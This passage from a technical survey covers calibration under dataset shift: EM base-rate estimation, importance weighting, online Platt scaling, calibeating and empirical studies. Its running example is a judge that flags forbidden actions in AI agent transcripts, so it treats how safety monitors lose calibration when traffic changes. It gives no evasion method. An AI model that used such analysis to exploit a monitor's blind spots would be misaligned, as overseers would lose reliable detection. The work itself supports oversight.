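Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. The procedure starts from the source base rate. It then uses the odds formula to correct every target case's probability to the current base rate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats these two steps. The table shows the base-rate estimates for the 10,000 transcripts, first with probabilities from the perfect source map and then with the judge's raw scores.

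| Round | From calibrated probabilities (0.97 and 0.17) | From raw scores (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20.2% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Limit | 2.0% | 0% |

EM fails on the raw scores because it uses them as if they were calibrated for a population that is half positive. Under that assumption, a score of 0.9 is nine times as common among positives as among negatives, but the true ratio is 33. With a ratio of nine, negatives alone would produce more high scores than the traffic contains, so EM estimates that there are no positives.

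*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) proves that EM's estimate approaches the true base rate if the classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense on the source and the classes have linearly independent score distributions. For two classes, the second condition only requires positives and negatives to have different score distributions. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proves a similar result. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, say that EM needs complete calibration, which they define as giving the true probability for every individual case, but this is stricter than necessary.

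These results are for large samples. Confusion-matrix inversion doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it does need t and f, and 25 labelled negatives give only a rough estimate of f. Suppose 20 of the 25 positives score 0.9. If no negatives do, the estimated base rate is 5%. If one does, the estimate is exactly zero, and if two do, it is negative. EM on a map fitted to the same 50 labels gives 5% if no negatives score 0.9 and zero otherwise. Neither method can give an estimate near 2%, however many negatives score 0.9.

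### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, go a step further and estimate the calibration error itself without target labels. For each bin of scores, their estimate of the target frequency is

(π′/π) × (share of source cases that are positive and in the bin) / (share of target cases in the bin).

Under label shift, the product of the first two factors is the share of target cases that are positive and in the bin. Dividing this by the share of all target cases in the bin gives the frequency of positives in the bin. In the running example, 40% of source cases are positive and score 0.9. Multiplying by 0.02/0.5 gives 1.6%, and dividing by the 4% of target cases with that score gives 0.40. LaSCal then chooses the temperature that brings the stated probabilities closest to these estimated frequencies.

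Popordanoska and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers with several classes, using target sets in which every class was equally common. On product reviews, the average calibration error fell from 19.2 without calibration to 6.1 with ordinary temperature scaling on source labels and 3.4 with LaSCal. EM combined with source calibration did slightly better, at 3.1. LaSCal had its clearest advantage on a set of 100 image classes, where its error was 5.9 and the next best method's was 25.1.

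That result may overstate how well the method works. Popordanoska and colleagues report that LaSCal produced a much higher temperature there than competing methods did. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability near 1% for every image. On a balanced target, those probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated class by class, but they carry little information about any particular image. Calibration error alone can't distinguish this from a real improvement, and a Brier score would have helped.

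A more basic problem for a detector of rare events is that a temperature cannot add a constant to the log-odds, which is the correction label shift requires. The estimated frequencies would be more useful than the fitted temperature, but they depend on an estimate of π′ and on enough data in each bin. In a test on tumour images, the estimated calibration error was furthest from the truth with 1,000 cases, and Popordanoska and colleagues give 4,000 as an example of a sufficient number.

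### Using a few target labels

A small labelled sample from the target removes the need to infer the base rate from scores. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* proposes a two-stage method. The first stage fits a binned map on plentiful source labels. The second estimates π′ as the share of positives in a small random sample of target labels, then applies the odds correction to the source map.

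Fewer target labels are enough because they have to determine only one number. To reduce the squared error to ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε target labels, compared with 1/ε^(3/2) for fitting a new binned map on target labels alone. For an ε of 0.01, that means 100 labels compared with 1,000, ignoring constants. A simulation in the paper used 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels, with a base rate that fell from 50% to 10%. The table gives the excess Brier score over a perfect map.

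| Method | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| Source map, uncorrected | 0.019 |
| New map from target labels only | 0.051 |
| Odds correction on the raw scores | 0.026 |
| Source map, then odds correction | 0.0034 |

The simulation satisfies the label shift assumption exactly, and its target base rate of 10% is easier to estimate than 2%. For a 2% rate and 90% confidence, the theorem behind the method requires about 6,900 target labels before it applies. This is a worst-case figure, but 100 random transcripts from the running example would contain only two positives on average. The theorem also multiplies the source map's squared error by a factor that depends on the size of the shift. For a shift from 50% to 2%, the factor is over 9,000, mainly because the odds correction is up to 49 times as steep as the source map near a probability of 1. Collecting more target labels does not reduce this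 part of the error.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Under covariate shift only the mix of cases changes, so the remedy is to give each labelled source case a weight equal to how much more common it is in the target:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

For any calibration map and any loss, the average loss in the target is a sum over cases x and labels y of Q(x) Q(y | x) × loss. Covariate shift allows P(y | x) to replace Q(y | x), and Q(x) equals w(x) P(x). The sum becomes one of P(x) P(y | x) × w(x) × loss, so

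average target loss = average source value of w(X) × loss.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) give this proof in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They conclude that the map that minimises the weighted log loss on the source also minimises the ordinary log loss on the target, so a team can fit Platt scaling for the target without target labels.

In the first section's example, a score of 0.7 goes with a 50% chance of a forbidden action in coding transcripts and a 10% chance in browsing transcripts. Suppose 100 labelled transcripts have this score, 80 coding (40 positive) and 20 browsing (2 positive), but the target mix at this score is 20% coding and 80% browsing. Each coding transcript gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each browsing transcript gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted positives total 40 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 = 18, out of a total weight of 100. The weighted frequency is therefore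 18%, which is correct for the target, while the unweighted frequency is 42%.

The weights have to depend on something besides the score. If they depended only on the score, all 100 transcripts would have the same weight and the frequency would stay at 42%. In practice, people often estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases, which requires no labels for Y. If c(x) is its probability that case x comes from the target and ρ is the share of target cases in its training data, Bayes' rule gives

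w(x) = [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × [c(x) / (1 − c(x))].

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier because a few cases count for most of the total. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals the number of cases when all weights are the same. In the example it is 100² / (80 × 0.0625 + 20 × 16) = 31, so the 100 labels are worth about 31. If the source had contained 99 coding transcripts and one browsing transcript, and the target had the reverse mix, the effective sample size would be 1.02. The estimate would be 0 or 1 give or take a percentage point, depending on the label of a single transcript.

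If the source contains no browsing transcripts, the identity fails because P(x) is zero where Q(x) isn't. The effective sample size is then misleadingly high. All 100 labelled transcripts are coding transcripts and get the same weight, so the formula returns 100. In Afrin and Shihab's transfers of judges between tasks, a classifier could typically separate source and target texts perfectly, yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. (They had also capped the largest weights, which makes the weights more even.) The AUROC of the classifier that separates source from target is therefore a useful check. A value near 1 means that the two populations barely overlap and that weighting cannot help, whatever the effective sample size.

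### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Both corrections assume a particular kind of shift, and the same unlabelled data can fit more than one kind equally well. Suppose the share of traffic that scores 0.9 doubles from 4% to 8%. Under label shift, the confusion-matrix formula gives a new base rate of 7.2%, and the odds correction raises the probability at 0.9 to 0.72. If instead there are more transcripts of the kind that score 0.9 but the probability at each score is unchanged, the probability at 0.9 stays at 0.40 and the new base rate is 3.6%. About 25 labels from the high-scoring group would usually be enough to tell which shift has occurred.

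Conditional shift is worse because it may be undetectable from unlabelled data. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two small examples. The first concerns a seemingly reasonable check, which compares the share of positives in source and target. (They call the difference in this share the accuracy gap because their judges score answers for correctness.) The score is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability and is used unchanged as the stated probability. In the source, the chance of a positive equals the score, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated and half of all cases are positive.

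Target A is identical to the source. In target B, the scores have the same distribution, but the chance of a positive is one minus the score. Half of the cases are positive in both targets, so both accuracy gaps are zero. The calibration error is 0 in A. In B, cases with a stated probability of 1/4 have a true chance of 3/4, and those with a stated probability of 3/4 have a true chance of 1/4, so the calibration error is 1/2.

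Afrin and Shihab show that a map's calibration error is at least the difference between its average stated probability and the actual share of positives, so a large difference proves that the map has failed. The uncorrected map for the half-positive set gives an average probability of 20% on traffic with a 2% base rate, so its calibration error must be at least 0.18. A map can still be miscalibrated when the difference is zero.

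The second construction covers every method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. All target cases have identical features and the same score. Their probability of being positive is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must output the same probability q. Its errors, |q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|, add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. Outputting q = 1/2 keeps the larger error to 1/4, the lowest possible value. More source labels or unlabelled target cases would not lower it, but the majority label among nine labelled target cases would identify the correct world 95% of the time.

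The construction is artificial, but the first section's change of rules about reading a colleague's mailbox puts a team in the same position.

### Three problems that are one

Some methods for shifted data estimate the base rate or the classifier's accuracy in the target data instead of calibrating its scores. Moreo proves that these problems are, in principle, no easier than calibration, because a perfect method for any one of the three would also solve the other two.

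The first section gave one of these reductions, which averages the calibrated probabilities to get the base rate. For the reverse, someone with a perfect base-rate estimator can apply it to each group of cases that share a score and assign the result to every case in the group as its probability. These probabilities are calibrated by definition.

Among cases that the classifier calls positive, accuracy is the share that really are positive. Among cases it calls negative, accuracy is the share that really are negative. In the running example with a cut at 0.5, these accuracies are 0.40 and 0.9958. The classifier calls 0.04 of cases positive and 0.96 negative, so the base rate is 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.0042 ≈ 0.02. If the probabilities are calibrated within each group, they can be used to calculate that group's accuracy.

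No general method can solve any of the three problems without target labels. The equivalence means that such a method would also solve calibration, which Afrin and Shihab's second construction shows is impossible without those labels. A tool that claims to predict accuracy on unlabelled data must therefore assume something about the shift, whether or not the assumption is documented.

The equivalence is less helpful for constructing methods, because the reductions require methods that are right on every subset of cases, and real methods are not. Confusion-matrix inversion gives exactly 2% for the running example as a whole. Applied only to the 400 transcripts that score 0.9, where r is 1, it gives (1 − 0.0245) / (0.8 − 0.0245), an impossible 126%, because selecting cases by score breaks the formula's label shift assumption. Moreo builds practical methods by adapting techniques from each problem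 to the others and finds them often competitive, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will work well.

### Labels that keep arriving

If someone labels cases throughout deployment, the calibration map can be updated as labels arrive, and some methods for doing this have guarantees that require no assumptions about how the population changes. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) study a version of Platt scaling that outputs a probability for each case, then uses the case's label to adjust the slope and intercept before the next one.

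Their guarantee concerns regret, the total log loss of these probabilities minus that of the best single Platt map, chosen with hindsight for the whole sequence. For any sequence of T cases with scores between 0.01 and 0.99, one version of the method has a regret of at most

22 B ln(BT),

where B limits the size of the slope and intercept, with √(α² + β²) ≤ B. The bound grows only with the logarithm of T, so the regret per case shrinks towards zero.

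The best map in the running example has α = 1.15 and β = −2.94, so B is about 3.2. If people labelled all 10,000 transcripts as they arrived, the regret would be at most 0.072 per case, so the average log loss would be at most 0.125, compared with 0.167 for the raw scores and 0.053 for the best map. After 50 labels, the bound on regret is about 7 per case, which is too large to be useful.

A method with low regret can still be miscalibrated, because even the best Platt map is miscalibrated when a logistic curve fits badly. Every predictable method also fails in the worst case. If each label is positive exactly when the stated probability is 0.5 or less, every stated probability differs from its label by at least 0.5.

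Calibeating addresses the first problem. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, coined the word for beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least the calibration part of that score. Their method replaces each forecast by the share of positives among earlier cases with the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the past days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. With b distinct forecasts, the Brier score after t cases is at most

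refinement part of the original forecasts + b (ln t + 1) / t,

for any sequence whatever. The second term is the price of learning the averages along the way. In a bin whose earlier labels average m, the i-th label y adds at most (y − m)²/i to the total penalty, compared with knowing the final average from the start. This is never more than 1/i, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is at most ln n + 1.

With the judge's two scores, the second term is 0.2 after 50 labels and 0.002 after 10,000. The calibration part of the judge's Brier score is 0.0188, so if the frequencies in the stream match those of the running example, calibeating is guaranteed to beat the raw scores after about 800 labels, and may well do so much earlier. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) allows the original forecasts to come from an arbitrary set, so they could be a judge's grades from 1 to 10 or its verbal verdicts instead of probabilities.

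Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, show that calibeating amounts to running a separate low-regret forecaster for each distinct forecast. They also prove that, for the Brier score and log loss, the lowest achievable total regret grows in proportion to both the number of distinct forecasts and the logarithm of the number of cases. Correcting a judge with ten grades therefore incurs about five times as much regret as correcting one with two. For finer scores, Gupta and Ramdas first apply online Platt scaling, then sort its output into ten bins and track the share of positives in each.

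In their experiments this combination had the lowest calibration error throughout, both on shuffled data and on data arranged to drift, such as bank customers sorted by age. They prove no calibration guarantee for it, however. Guaranteed calibration against any sequence requires randomness, so that nothing can anticipate the exact probability. Their randomised version has an expected calibration error of at most

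ε/2 + 2 / (ε√T)

with bins of width ε. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.25 after 10,000 labels and 0.07 after a million. Chen and colleagues give the first method for two classes that achieves both calibration and the best possible calibeating rate.

The guarantees for online Platt scaling and calibeating hold for any sequence, but only relative to the best single map for the whole period. Suppose transcripts with a certain score are never positive in the first half of the year and always positive in the second. The best fixed probability for them is 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.25, and calibeating is guaranteed only to do nearly as well. A method that discarded old labels could do far better, and Gupta and Ramdas suggest controlling regret on recent data as future work. On their real datasets, refitting ordinary Platt scaling at regular intervals on all the labels so far worked almost as well as the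 online version, but it did much worse on some simulated drifts.

The guarantees also cover only the cases that people label, so labelling just the transcripts that the judge flags is not enough. Labelling a random 1% of the traffic would be enough, but it would then take 80,000 transcripts to collect the 800 labels after which calibeating is guaranteed to help.

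## Experiments on calibration under shift

A calibration map can remain accurate when the population changes. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift a score's calibrated probability stays correct exactly when cases with that score have the same average chance of being positive in both populations. Researchers cannot check this condition with source labels alone, so they fit a map on one population and measure its errors on another.

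Most of these tests use image classifiers with many classes. They examine the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen class, and use ECE to compare confidence with accuracy. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

### Corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison. They trained classifiers on two photo collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), and fitted a temperature on ordinary validation images. They then tested the classifiers on 80 corrupted copies of each test set, covering 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities. They also tested models that predicted clicks on online adverts, replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values. The table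 gives the ECE on the median shifted test set, with the upper quartile in brackets.

| Data | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Advert clicks | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that post-hoc calibration falls short under shift. On images, it did worse than averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks, but much better than leaving the scores alone. Temperature scaling worsened calibration only on the advert data, where the median Brier score also rose, from 0.385 to 0.391.

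Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. They fitted four kinds of calibration map on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the rest, which were corrupted in 19 ways at five severities each. They also tested the maps on real photographs from ImageNet-V2, which repeats the original collection procedure, and ImageNet-A, which contains images chosen because they had fooled an older network.

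On clean images, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. The maps still improved the newer models' calibration under mild corruption (severities 1 and 2). At severities 4 and 5, however, every map raised EVA's ECE; temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. On the real photographs, the maps improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and they worsened EVA's on both. They still improved calibration on both collections for two of the older models, ResNet and the Vision Transformer.

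### Why a correction can help one model and harm another

Corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. This can offset a model's underconfidence, so its raw scores become better calibrated as the images get worse. Hekler and colleagues observed this in the newer models, whose raw ECE fell as severity rose.

In a two-class example with invented numbers, two models are each right on 80% of clean images and 65% of corrupted ones, and each gives the same confidence to every image of the same kind. Fitting a temperature on clean images divides the first model's log-odds by 1.58, which lowers its confidence, and the second's by 0.61, which raises it.

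| | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence, clean | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After the map, clean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Raw confidence, corrupted | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| After the map, corrupted | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error when corrupted, raw | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Error when corrupted, after the map | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After calibration, both models have the same error on corrupted images. This is half the first model's raw error but ten times the second's, only because the second model's raw scores happened to suit that level of corruption. Comparing a calibration map with the raw scores under shift is therefore a poor way to judge the map. In the ImageNet tests, the newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones after calibration, even under severe shift. Raw scores that happened to suit the shift may also explain why calibration did harm on the advert data, if that model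 was slightly underconfident before the shift.

A team cannot rely on such a cancellation, because it depends on the model, the severity, and the training data. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to one with scarce calibration data. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and fitted a temperature on 400 clean satellite images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

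At the third of five cloud severity levels, the encoders' average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling slightly raised average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Almost every model was overconfident.

The temperature had almost no effect because the average ECE on the clean images was already below 0.04, which left little to correct. A temperature fitted to those images should be close to 1, so it leaves the scores nearly unchanged on any image. More clean labels would only have made the estimate of that temperature more precise. A much higher temperature would have suited the cloudy images but made the clean ones underconfident. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that accounts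 for uncertainty about its own fit. This roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images didn't help either. The rank correlation between the encoders' calibration on clean images and on cloudy ones was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. As the corruption grew, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions also stopped improving accuracy, because the model was confident in many of its errors. The shift was hard to detect from the scores, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for it in the encoder's internal features instead.

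### What artificial corruptions can and cannot show

Artificially corrupting an image doesn't change its subject or recorded label, so if calibration gets worse, the damage to the image must be the cause. Researchers can vary the strength of the corruption to see where a calibration map starts to fail. These tests show that a map can fail badly even when the base rate and the labelling standard are constant.

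Experiments that corrupt every test image equally don't test for changes in class proportions, because the share of each class stays the same. A calibration map that stays accurate under all 95 ImageNet corruptions might therefore fail when it is fitted on data that are half positive and applied to traffic that is 2% positive. Corruptions are also designed to make the task harder, but a real shift can make it easier.

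Severity levels are also hard to translate into real conditions. Lehmann and colleagues tuned the opacity of their clouds separately for each dataset, so a given level doesn't represent the same physical condition in every dataset. At the highest level, cloud covers the whole image, and the label may no longer be recoverable. The tests also don't measure how often a deployed model would meet each level. The maps helped EVA under mild artificial corruption but harmed it on ImageNet-V2, a moderate shift, so the levels don't transfer simply to real photographs.

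### Real shifts, and a few unrelated images

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied the calibration of 420 trained models under real changes in the data. Their eight tasks included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different places, and a move from photographs to sketches and clip art. Some tasks changed several things at once. For instance, the test chest X-rays came from a different hospital system than the training ones, with different scanners, patients and disease rates.

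For a single model, the most effective change was adding images unrelated to any of the tasks to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, amounting to about 10% of the set, labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class, and fitted the calibration map as usual. Maps fitted this way had the best ECE and Brier scores under shift on all eight tasks. When every kind of map was fitted with the textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant. Energy-based calibration, which was designed for shift and had performed best in earlier tests on artificial corruptions, did no better than temperature scaling when both used the textures.

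The added images work by lowering confidence. Suppose a model with 17 classes gives the same confidence to 100 calibration images, 90 of which it classifies correctly, and to ten textures. Each texture counts as 1/17 of a correct answer, so the fitted confidence falls from 90% to about 82%. If accuracy then drops under shift, the lower figure is closer to the actual accuracy. If it doesn't drop, the model is underconfident, and calibration error on unshifted data rose substantially on several tasks.

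Ensembles were an exception. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged three models, adding textures often worsened calibration both under shift and on ordinary data. Averaging already tends to lower confidence, so adding textures may have lowered it too far. Calibrating each model on ordinary data before averaging gave the best results under shift.

The method can overstate the probability of rare events. Suppose a team has 100 random transcripts, two of them positive, and adds ten unrelated texts with a label of 50%. The labels now average 7/110, or 6.4%, and the predictions of a map with an intercept must have the same average. If the unrelated texts score like ordinary transcripts, the map will overstate the base rate threefold. Labelling them with the base rate would avoid this, but the image experiments did not test it. Those experiments also used far larger calibration sets, with more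 than 6,000 images in each task for which the paper lists a size.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression compared

A flexible calibration map can fit the source data more closely, but this helps only while the target data resemble the source. Hekler and colleagues tested six models. On clean ImageNet images, isotonic regression and a spline map calibrated all six better than temperature scaling did. The gap narrowed as the images became more corrupted, and at the highest severity temperature scaling worked better for the Vision Transformer.

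*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared the two methods separately in four conditions within one dataset. Negative changes in the Brier score are improvements. The slope comes from regressing the labels on the map's log-odds, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme.

| Condition | Brier change, temperature | Brier change, isotonic | Slope, temperature | Slope, isotonic |
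|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Isotonic regression did harm in three of the four conditions, and temperature scaling in none. This is weak evidence because Virdee does not name the dataset or the conditions and gives no intervals for these figures. The isotonic slopes may also exaggerate the harm, because isotonic regression often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which pull the slope towards zero even after clipping.

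### Refitting on a few labels from the new population

A team that can label some target cases does not have to assume that the source map transfers. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, measured how much such labels help. They used three English datasets of short texts that people had labelled for emotion: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). All three include anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They trained a classifier on each dataset and applied it to the other two, which gives six transfers per emotion, or 30 in all.

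Outputs trained on different datasets can score the same label very differently. In one comparison, a single network had a separate output for each dataset and was run on 2,765 BRIGHTER texts. The output trained on BRIGHTER marked 70.8% of the texts as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6%. The two outputs still ranked the texts in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Adding a constant to one output's log-odds can remove most of a disagreement like this.

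The next table shows how much the transferred classifiers' average Brier score exceeds that of a classifier trained on the target dataset and given the same correction. EM estimates the base rate from unlabelled scores, as described earlier.

| Correction | What it needs from the target | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.112 |
| Shift by the known difference in base rates | the base rate | 0.055 |
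| EM | unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
| EM after calibration on the source | unlabelled texts | 0.125 |
| Fitted shift (intercept only) | labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | labelled texts | 0.023 |

Correcting for the target's true base rate removed half of the excess error. Estimating that rate with EM increased the error, even after source calibration. This suggests that the datasets violate the label shift assumption, which requires fearful film subtitles to look like fearful Reddit comments. Fitting only the intercept of Platt scaling on target labels removed 72% of the excess, and fitting the slope as well helped very little.

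Those fits used all the development texts available for each target. Öhman and Koufakou then repeated the fitted shift and Platt scaling with random samples of 25, 50 and 100 target texts, and the results differed across the three datasets.

On XED, calibrating on about 50 labelled texts worked nearly as well as calibrating on the full development set of 2,810. This agrees with the earlier formula, under which fitting two parameters to 50 labels adds at most about 0.01 to the Brier score.

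GoEmotions needed larger random samples because its emotions are rare and small samples often contained no positive texts. In those cases, the researchers left the scores uncorrected. When they made sure that both classes were present, 25 texts came close to the result from the full set of 5,426, so most of the labelling effort with random sampling had gone into finding any positives at all. Labelling some high-scoring cases, as suggested earlier, makes positives easier to find.

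On BRIGHTER, the remaining error changed little as the sample grew, so sampling error cannot explain most of it. The transfers from XED to BRIGHTER, which had the largest remaining error, point to two sources. The first column of figures is the rank correlation between the two datasets' outputs on the same texts, and the rest are excess Brier scores.

| Label | Rank correlation | Raw | Fitted shift | Platt | Isotonic |
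|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.80 | 0.404 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.039 |
| Joy | 0.45 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| Surprise | 0.33 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.073 |

For the fear class, the ranking was good, but the logistic curve seems to have had the wrong shape. Isotonic regression, fitted to the same labels, left less than half as much calibration error as Platt scaling.

For surprise, the classifier trained on XED ranked BRIGHTER's texts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.88 for the classifier trained on BRIGHTER. Of the 103 texts that the BRIGHTER classifier placed in the top quarter for surprise and the XED classifier placed in the bottom quarter, BRIGHTER's annotators had marked 66 as surprised. A calibration map that preserves the order of the scores cannot raise those texts above ones the XED classifier scored higher, however many labels are used to fit it. The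 remedy is a different classifier, or one retrained on target labels.

A team can tell these situations apart with the labels it already has. If doubling the sample hardly changes the error on held-out target cases, the team should check AUROC on the target. A good AUROC suggests that the error comes from the shape of the map, while a poor one suggests that it comes from the classifier. Comparing two classifiers without labels cannot replace this check. Of the 23 transfers with a rank correlation of at least 0.70, 15 still lost at least half of the target classifier's ability to separate positives from negatives. The full BRIGHTER development set contains only 115 texts, so the experiment could not show what thousands of labels would do for a more flexible map.

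*Baszta* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful Polish text, reports a similar contrast. On a new dataset, Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on source data raised the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, only from 0.178 to about 0.22. In a separate test, the developers fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category of harm on 172 texts from the new dataset. F1 on the other 348 texts was 0.699, compared with 0.493 for the raw scores at a threshold of 0.5. The gain almost certainly came from the thresholds rather than the temperatures, which the paper credits, because a temperature doesn't change the order of the scores and so can't raise the best F1 that a threshold can reach. The gain therefore provides little evidence about calibration.

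### When the labelling standard changes

The meaning of a positive label can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose that six out of ten readers would call each transcript with a certain score forbidden. If the calibration set records the majority verdict, every such transcript is positive, and a map fitted on enough of them gives a probability of 1. If it records the verdict of one randomly chosen reader, the map gives 0.6. Both maps are calibrated, but each only for the kind of verdict it was fitted on.

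Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much worse probabilities score against the spread of human answers when the temperature is fitted to ordinary single labels instead of to that spread. The study used CIFAR-10H, in which about 51 people labelled each image, and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another (for example, whether it follows). Dogah fitted a temperature each way and compared the resulting Brier scores on held-out cases.

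The first temperature was worse than the second by only 0.002 to 0.003 on the images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on the sentence pairs, where the temperature fitted to the spread was 2 to 3.5 times as high. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern. The size of the gap matters more than its sign, since a positive gap is close to guaranteed when only the second temperature was fitted to the measure used in the comparison.

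The large gaps on sentence pairs probably overstate the effect of the labelling standard, because the inputs changed too. ChaosNLI consists of examples chosen for their ambiguity, while the first temperature was fitted to ordinary examples. In five of the six language tests, the temperature fitted to the spread also had the lower ECE against majority labels, which a change of labelling standard alone would not explain. The image test better isolates the labelling standard, and the effect there was small because people mostly agreed.

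Dogah recommends collecting several labels per case and fitting the map to their distribution. With a small budget, it is usually better to label more cases, each by one randomly chosen reader. On average, a single reader's verdict equals the share of readers who would say yes, so the fitted map aims at the same probabilities. Fifty verdicts on 50 transcripts also contain more information about the map than five verdicts on each of ten, because verdicts on the same transcript tend to agree. Some repeated labels are still useful for measuring how much readers disagree and for checking whether a new team of readers applies the rules as the old one did.

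## Records of deployed prediction models over time

In most of the last section's experiments, the population changed in a single step, from clean images to damaged ones or from one dataset to another, but in a hospital it changes gradually. Hospitals use models to predict, for example, which patients will develop kidney injury, and later record which patients did. Researchers can use these outcomes as labels with little extra work, so they can follow a model's calibration for years.

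### How fast calibration drifts

Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, used national records from US veterans' hospitals to compare seven types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. One set of models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports how these models, built from 2003 admissions, performed in tests up to 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the base rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

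If only the base rate had changed, the right correction after nine years would have been a shift of −0.23 in log-odds. This is smaller in magnitude than the standard error of a shift estimated from 50 labels, which is at least 1/√(50 × 0.25) = 0.28 when half the labels are positive. A team that refitted its calibration map every year on 50 fresh labels would probably have harmed calibration more than the drift did.

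Drift can be faster. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The log-odds shift needed to correct the average prediction grew from roughly −0.33 to −1.05, while AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. Predictions rose because surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors. That rise accounted for nearly half of the growth in the shift and could not have been detected from the death rate alone.

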